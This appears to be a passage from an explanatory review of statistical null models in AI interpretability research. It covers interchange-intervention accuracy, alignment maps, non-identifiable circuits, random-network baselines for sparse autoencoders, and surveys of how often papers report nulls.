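The paper's minimality results for the docstring circuit are inconsistent. The main results list the circuit as passing, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the useless ones. The greater-than and IOI circuits fail more clearly. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

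### Swapping activations between two inputs

A circuit shows where a computation happens but not which algorithm it follows. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers change one of its intermediate values, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm's output still matches the network's.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses a simple algorithm for IOI. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is "Juana".

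Now take a second sentence with other names in the order ABAB. If the algorithm reads the first sentence but its stored order comes from the second, it answers "Kristi". The researcher makes the same swap in the network by replacing the part of its activations thought to hold the order with the same part from the second sentence. If the network now answers "Kristi" too, the swap counts as a match. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that match:

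IIA = (number of swaps where network and algorithm agree) / (number of swaps)

Guessing between the two names scores about 50%. A swap that has no effect also scores about 50% if the network solves the task and half of the sentence pairs have the same order, because the answer should stay the same for those pairs.

The order is unlikely to be stored in a single unit of the network, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the list back into activations. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains the map to make as many swaps as possible match. Like a probe, the map itself can therefore learn part of the task.

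### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
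- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. A real number has infinitely many digits, so it can identify one input among infinitely many. The map writes such a number into every position of its list. After a swap, the list identifies both sentences, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer. The map then converts the list into activations that make the network give that answer, so the network never has to compute the order of the names.

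The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. Swapping a sentence with itself changes nothing, so a network that gets the sentence wrong still gets it wrong after the swap. But test sets rarely include such swaps, so the theorem doesn't establish how well a random network can score in practice.

### Random networks that score 100%

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their flexible map was a reversible neural network with up to eight layers. Only the two larger models learned the IOI task in training, but the map could match the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

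In most of these experiments, the same names appeared in the sentences used to train and test the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, even a flexible map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. The perfect score for random networks therefore seems to depend on the map learning what to do with particular names. Testing on new names is a simple control that distinguished the trained model from the random one here.

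On other tasks, testing on new inputs may not be enough to keep a random network from passing. In one task, a small network reads four random vectors and must output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The best of five flexible maps scored over 80% on a random network, compared with 50% for guessing. The test vectors were new, so the map can't have memorized them and probably learned to compare vectors.

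Even the flexible map failed on some algorithms. In one version of the vector task, the algorithm stores the whole first vector instead of the result of a comparison. On the trained network, its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. With 1,000 training examples, the flexible map reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map they trained was too small to represent the perfect map that they prove exists.

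### What a linear map can still tell apart

Most studies use linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues restrict theirs to rotations and reflections. Such a map can't compare two vectors or check the order of names, so the network has to do that. On the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose with the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end.

The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues chose a task that two algorithms solve equally well, because (a and b) or (b and c) always equals b and (a or c). They trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's results there. They then tested each network for both algorithms.

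| Network trained to use | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Flexible map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | About 100% | About 75% | Close to 100% |
| b and (a or c) | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm both times with a linear map, but both algorithms passed with the flexible map. Even with a linear map, the wrong algorithm scored 65% or 75%, well above the 50% for a swap that does nothing. A score of 75% is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless a plausible rival scores lower on the same network.

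Sutter and colleagues don't think these results prove linear maps are right. They know of no formal reason to prefer them, and a linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps, too, can learn some of the task. Networks may also store some information in a form that a linear map can't isolate. But linear maps can isolate more than it might seem. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and a linear map can pick out the plane containing the circle and swap the whole plane.

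Researchers had the same disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. The case for limits seems stronger for causal tests, which are supposed to show how the network uses information, not only whether it is present. Any computation the map performs therefore weakens the result.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can pass causal tests at the same time in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

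They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from the algorithm, testing two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, and found 159 mappings onto the network with an IIA of 100%.

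The number of circuit readings grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts overstate the disagreement. The paper's appendix lists 24 readings of a single circuit. In half of them, one unit is on unless both inputs are 1, and another is on only if both inputs are 0, so the second is never on while the first is off. We could label a later unit that reads both as "on if either is on" or "copies the first", and the two labels would agree on every possible input. If we count readings as the same when they differ only in this way, the 24 readings reduce to six.

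Swapping activations can distinguish such labels because it creates combinations that no input produces. If the second unit's activation comes from a run with two 0s and the other activations come from a run with two 1s, the second unit is on while the first is off, and the two labels predict different results.

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, though they don't report how many. These networks really did compute the gate, so they are not quite dead salmon, but they show that training isn't needed for several explanations to fit.

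### What causal tests rule out

The same study contains good evidence for causal tests. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas that could build XOR from simpler gates within the network's depth. All 56 give the correct answer for every input, so a test of only inputs and outputs could not have rejected any of them. The causal test rejected all but the four that had a perfect match.

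In this search, each intermediate value had to correspond directly to one or more units, without a trained map. An unrestricted map would have let all 56 formulas pass in a network that met the five conditions. The strength of an IIA of 100% as evidence therefore depends on which maps the researcher allowed.

Some researchers argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations can change a network's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. An explanation based on such a swap misrepresents how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control what the network does. That is a good defence if the aim is to steer the network, but it doesn't support the claim that the network follows the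 proposed algorithm when nobody is intervening.

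## Which null model should a claim be tested against?

The right null depends on the claim. The table compares nine nulls by what each keeps, what it destroys and which claim it can refute.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | A claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation of equal size | Model, data, size | The choice of parts | These parts matter more than others |
| Fixed rule, such as the image centre | Regularities in the data | Any use of the model | The score reflects the model |
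| All weights random | Architecture, input | Everything learned | The network learned this |
| All weights random except the word vectors | The same, plus what the word vectors learned | Learning in the layers above | The layers work this out |
| One block re-initialized | Training everywhere else | What that block learned | This block is needed for it |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances between activations | The role of single units | Single neurons stand for concepts |
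| Shuffled labels | Activations, label frequencies | The link between the two | The activations carry this information |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early | What it learned later | This mechanism explains a later ability |
| Network trained on another task | Architecture, general effects of training | What is specific to the task | Training on this task produced it |

Whether a null model is useful depends on the claim being tested. A random rotation mixes all the units in a layer but leaves the distances between activations unchanged. It can test whether single neurons are special, because a neuron that stands for one concept should lose that meaning after the mixing. It can't test a linear probe, which scores the same before and after because its weights can undo the rotation.

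Re-initializing one block gives clear evidence only if the score stays the same, which shows that the property didn't depend on what the block had learned. If the score drops, the block may have computed the property, or its random output may have disrupted later layers that weren't trained on such inputs.

Random weights are often too weak a baseline for claims about what a network learned from particular data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses them to measure what training adds, but it mainly compares models trained on short stories with models trained on code. Both are trained and evaluated the same way, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the content of the data.

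### Details that change a null

Nulls with the same name can differ in which components they sample and how many sets they draw. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) switches off components that seem to matter for storytelling and compares the effect with the average over 10 random sets of the same size. It draws these sets from all components, including the targeted ones, which makes the null slightly harder to beat. With only 10 random sets, the p-value can't fall below 1/11 (about 0.09), so the comparison can't serve as a test at the 0.05 level.

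A random direction can also mean several things. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies a direction in a language model's activations that is supposed to encode which answer option a cue pointed to. It compares this direction's effect with the effects of two others. The first is drawn at random with the same spread as the real activations, to test whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The second is fitted in the usual way, but on training data with the answer options shuffled, to test whether the fitting procedure produces the effect without any information about the cue.

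A direction can beat a random direction but do no better than one the same procedure finds using meaningless labels. This happens when the procedure picks directions that strongly influence the answer regardless of the labels.

Korznikov and colleagues also drew the random directions for the frozen-decoder autoencoders in two ways. Directions matched to the spread of the activations worked better than directions drawn uniformly. The matched directions are still random, but they include information about where the activations usually lie.

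*Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) found a similar effect in tables that list which properties people associate with which words. Most entries in such a table are zero. When the researchers shuffled the properties but kept this sparsity, word vectors predicted the shuffled table significantly better than they predicted a table of random numbers, although neither table had any real connection to the word vectors. A researcher who used only the random numbers as a null would mistake the effect of sparsity for shared meaning.

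### A score that passes one null and fails another

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, tested the same kind of structure against a weak null and a strong one. scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, represents each gene as a vector. Kendiukhov used persistent homology to look for loops in the arrangement of these vectors, such as a ring of genes with an empty middle. This method connects genes within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases the distance, and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. The score is the total lifetime of all loops.

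The weak null shuffles each coordinate of the vectors separately among the genes. The real vectors had significantly more loop structure than 20 such shuffles in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 layers for immune tissue and a second lung dataset.

For the strong null, Kendiukhov linked each gene to its nearest neighbours, usually 12, then rewired the links at random without changing how many links each gene had. None of the 24 tests against this null was significant.

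Passing the weak null shows only that the coordinates are related to one another, which is true of almost any data with clusters. It doesn't show that scGPT learned the loops. An untrained scGPT might pass too, and none of the five nulls Kendiukhov lists randomizes the model's weights.

Kendiukhov concludes from the failure that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. The result seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the rewired graphs still have about as much loop structure as the real one, even though rewiring destroys the pattern of neighbours.

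The strong null may also be unfair. In real data, a gene's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, which fills in loops. Random links rarely do this, so rewiring can create loops that have nothing to do with genes. A stricter null isn't always better, because it can add structure as well as remove it.

Another of Kendiukhov's nulls controls for shared activity. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors, whether or not one regulates the other. Kendiukhov therefore grouped pairs of genes by how closely their activity matched and by their number of links, and shuffled the regulation labels only within each group. If a score beats this null, shared activity is unlikely to explain it.

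An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses in this study. About 27 were positive against the first null used, but fewer than 15 passed a final audit, which required each score to exceed the highest threshold from any null. The audit is conservative, but failing it doesn't by itself show which alternative explanation is correct.

### Is the method at fault, or is the structure real?

When a method finds structure in a network with random weights, some researchers blame the method. Others reply that the structure is real, because random layers preserve much of their input.

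*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that methods that study a layer's activations in isolation find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". For example, suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. Someone who studies its activations will find the curve and may wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

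In another example from the post, a network processes red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder needs two active latents to describe a red square by colour and shape, but only one if it has a latent for "red square". Because training rewards the autoencoder for keeping few latents active, it will learn a latent for each of the four combinations, which the network doesn't use.

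On this view, a random network is the extreme case, because its activations contain the structure of the text but it has learned no computation that uses this structure. The post recommends methods that account for how later layers use the activations, or that analyse the weights directly. It expresses doubt that any current method solves all of its examples.

The criticism is weaker when the goal is to learn what a network is representing, because a latent for "red square" still tells a person that, even if the network divides up the concept differently. One reader of the post also objected that researchers can't judge safety from weights alone. The same weights might be safe for one kind of input and dangerous for another, so researchers also need to know what the data mean.

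Heap and colleagues provide evidence for the other reading. They argue that multiplying by random weights leaves the active features intact. They also passed structured artificial data and pure noise through a small untrained network, and trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs in each case. On the inputs, autoencoders could reconstruct the structured data with much sparser latents than the noise. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that a random network makes its output look sparse almost regardless of the input.

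This result supports only part of the claim that the structure is real. Some of the structure comes from the input, but some comes from the architecture and would appear even with noise. Scores for written descriptions seem to depend more on the input, since they were near chance in the noise control. However, that control used a trained language model, not a random one.

Several experiments could help tell the readings apart:

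- Apply the method to the input alone, such as the word vectors before the first layer. If the score is just as high, the random layers may only have passed the structure on.
- Feed noise to the random network. If the score stays high, it comes from the method or the architecture.
- Use artificial data with known features, and check whether the latents found after the random layers are active at the right times. If they are, the method has correctly found structure that survived.
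- In the trained network, change the structure and see whether the output changes as predicted. This tests whether the network uses it, which a comparison with random weights can't show.

The Apollo post reports latents in GPT-2 small that respond to a word's position in the text. They appear before the first layer and come from the vectors that encode position, so a randomized GPT-2 that kept these vectors would probably have them too. This is why the first experiment matters for an example in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, where a participant mentions a position latent as something an autoencoder wouldn't find in a random network.

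Both sides can be right, because they often defend different claims. If the claim is that the activations contain word identity, finding it in a random network confirms the claim for that network too. But similar results in a random network count against the claim that training produced the latents. For sparse autoencoders, this second claim needs evidence beyond an average description score, such as Heap and colleagues' finding that only trained models had latents with accurate descriptions and many different words.

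### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a poll, and distinguishes four ways it can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the explanation changes with the random seed, dataset or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
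- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a probe can read a concept from the activations, for instance, and the researcher claims that the network computes it.

Standard statistical methods deal with the first problem, and null models deal with much of the last. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest of the four problems.

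It proposes these steps for reporting a result:

1. State the behaviour and inputs to be explained, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the chosen explanation.
3. Check whether the evidence supports a single explanation, and otherwise report the whole set that fits.
4. Show the uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with other seeds or data.
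5. Compare the result with explicit nulls.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

The paper introduces mathematical notation for the first step, but not everyone needs to use it. Researchers only need to be able to answer these questions when asked. They can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers will be able to see that they did.

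### How expensive are nulls?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these practices need not take much compute, even for large models. Rotating activations, re-initializing a block or shuffling labels requires at most one run of the network per input and no retraining of the network. Researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations.

This is realistic for a single test of a linear probe, but the number of draws rises quickly with more tests. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction takes at least 239 draws per layer. Each draw also takes more compute when the explanation method needs its own training. Heap and colleagues trained each of their main autoencoders on 100 million tokens, so the 20 random networks needed for a p-value below 0.05 would require two billion training tokens for each layer studied. Most researchers may only have enough compute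 to train autoencoders on a few random networks and report the spread.

### Beating a null doesn't make an explanation unique

The paper's appendix gives a minimal example of non-identifiability. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to 0.

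A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. Both beat the empty circuit, which always outputs 0. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are the same size and play identical roles. The correct report would be that either pathway is enough.

More interventions can settle the question. If researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

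*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this remedy for causal methods, where the usual problem is that several pathways can each produce the behaviour. For probes, attribution maps and autoencoders, it recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation, because too many explanations fit the same data.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) divides the latents of sparse autoencoders into stable ones, which reappear when training starts from a different random seed, and unstable ones, which don't. On average, the unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable latents responded to things like punctuation, formatting and fragments of words, while some stable latents represented broader concepts.

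A latent that responds to one punctuation mark can have an accurate description and score well above a random latent. But if a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations with a different seed, has no such latent, that score doesn't show that the network itself treats the mark as a separate feature. Comparisons with random latents can't detect this problem, so retraining with another seed is a useful additional check.

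### Objections to the statistical approach

Some researchers think the field needs better methods, not more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probe capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is only partly convincing, because Apollo's proposal to study how later layers use activations would change what researchers measure, which adding null draws to an existing method cannot do. But a new method would still need a null to show that its scores mean something.

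Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that non-identifiability is an even bigger problem for realists than for people who only want a useful summary, because realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

Pragmatists judge explanations by whether they help with a task, such as finding a model's mistakes. The paper shares this aim but argues that a test of usefulness can also produce a dead salmon if it has no null model. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, heatmaps made without access to the classifier helped people about as much as real ones did. Pragmatists do have a good answer to the problem of uniqueness, though. If two explanations both help engineers fix a model, it may not matter which one is true.

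The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems sensible, because requiring comparisons with 20 random networks before anyone examines an unusual latent would slow research for little benefit. The exemption should end when a researcher presents the hypothesis as a finding. The paper also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation, and systems that don't fit its causal framework.

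### How many studies report a null?

No published count of this seems to exist, in genomics or in interpretability research more generally. The available surveys count related practices.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 86% used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate their explanations, and 2.81% ran laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successful examples, usually without mentioning how many others they had checked. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with the language model 98% of the time. The extracted information doesn't include whether a paper used a null model.

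Zhou and colleagues' minimum standards include comparing explanations with a null of random importance scores and, for DNA, considering a second null that applies the same method to sequences with shuffled letters. They also recommend reporting faithfulness as a margin over random masking.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well five methods locate the short stretches of DNA where certain proteins bind, and they describe a drop in typical overlap to between 0.2 and 0.4 as a serious deterioration. If a sequence has 200 letters and the binding site has 6, a randomly placed window of 6 letters would have an average overlap of about 0.03, so an overlap of 0.2 would be well above chance. But they centred each sequence on the strongest binding signal, so always choosing the middle might also score well, as it does with photographs. Their main results don't include a random baseline or a centre baseline.

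Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, using a language model that agreed with 88% of 25 manual answers. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including user studies. A faithfulness test need not include a random baseline, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how many papers used a null model.

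Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 38.2% had relied on sanity checks, which could include randomizing weights but also much looser checks. Another 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a major difficulty.

The largest catalogue of metrics, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, but it doesn't show how often researchers compare scores with chance either. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* calls random sets of equal size "common practice" in its field but gives no figure. Both surveys of papers already used language models to extract answers, so adding a question about nulls would be an easy way to get a figure.
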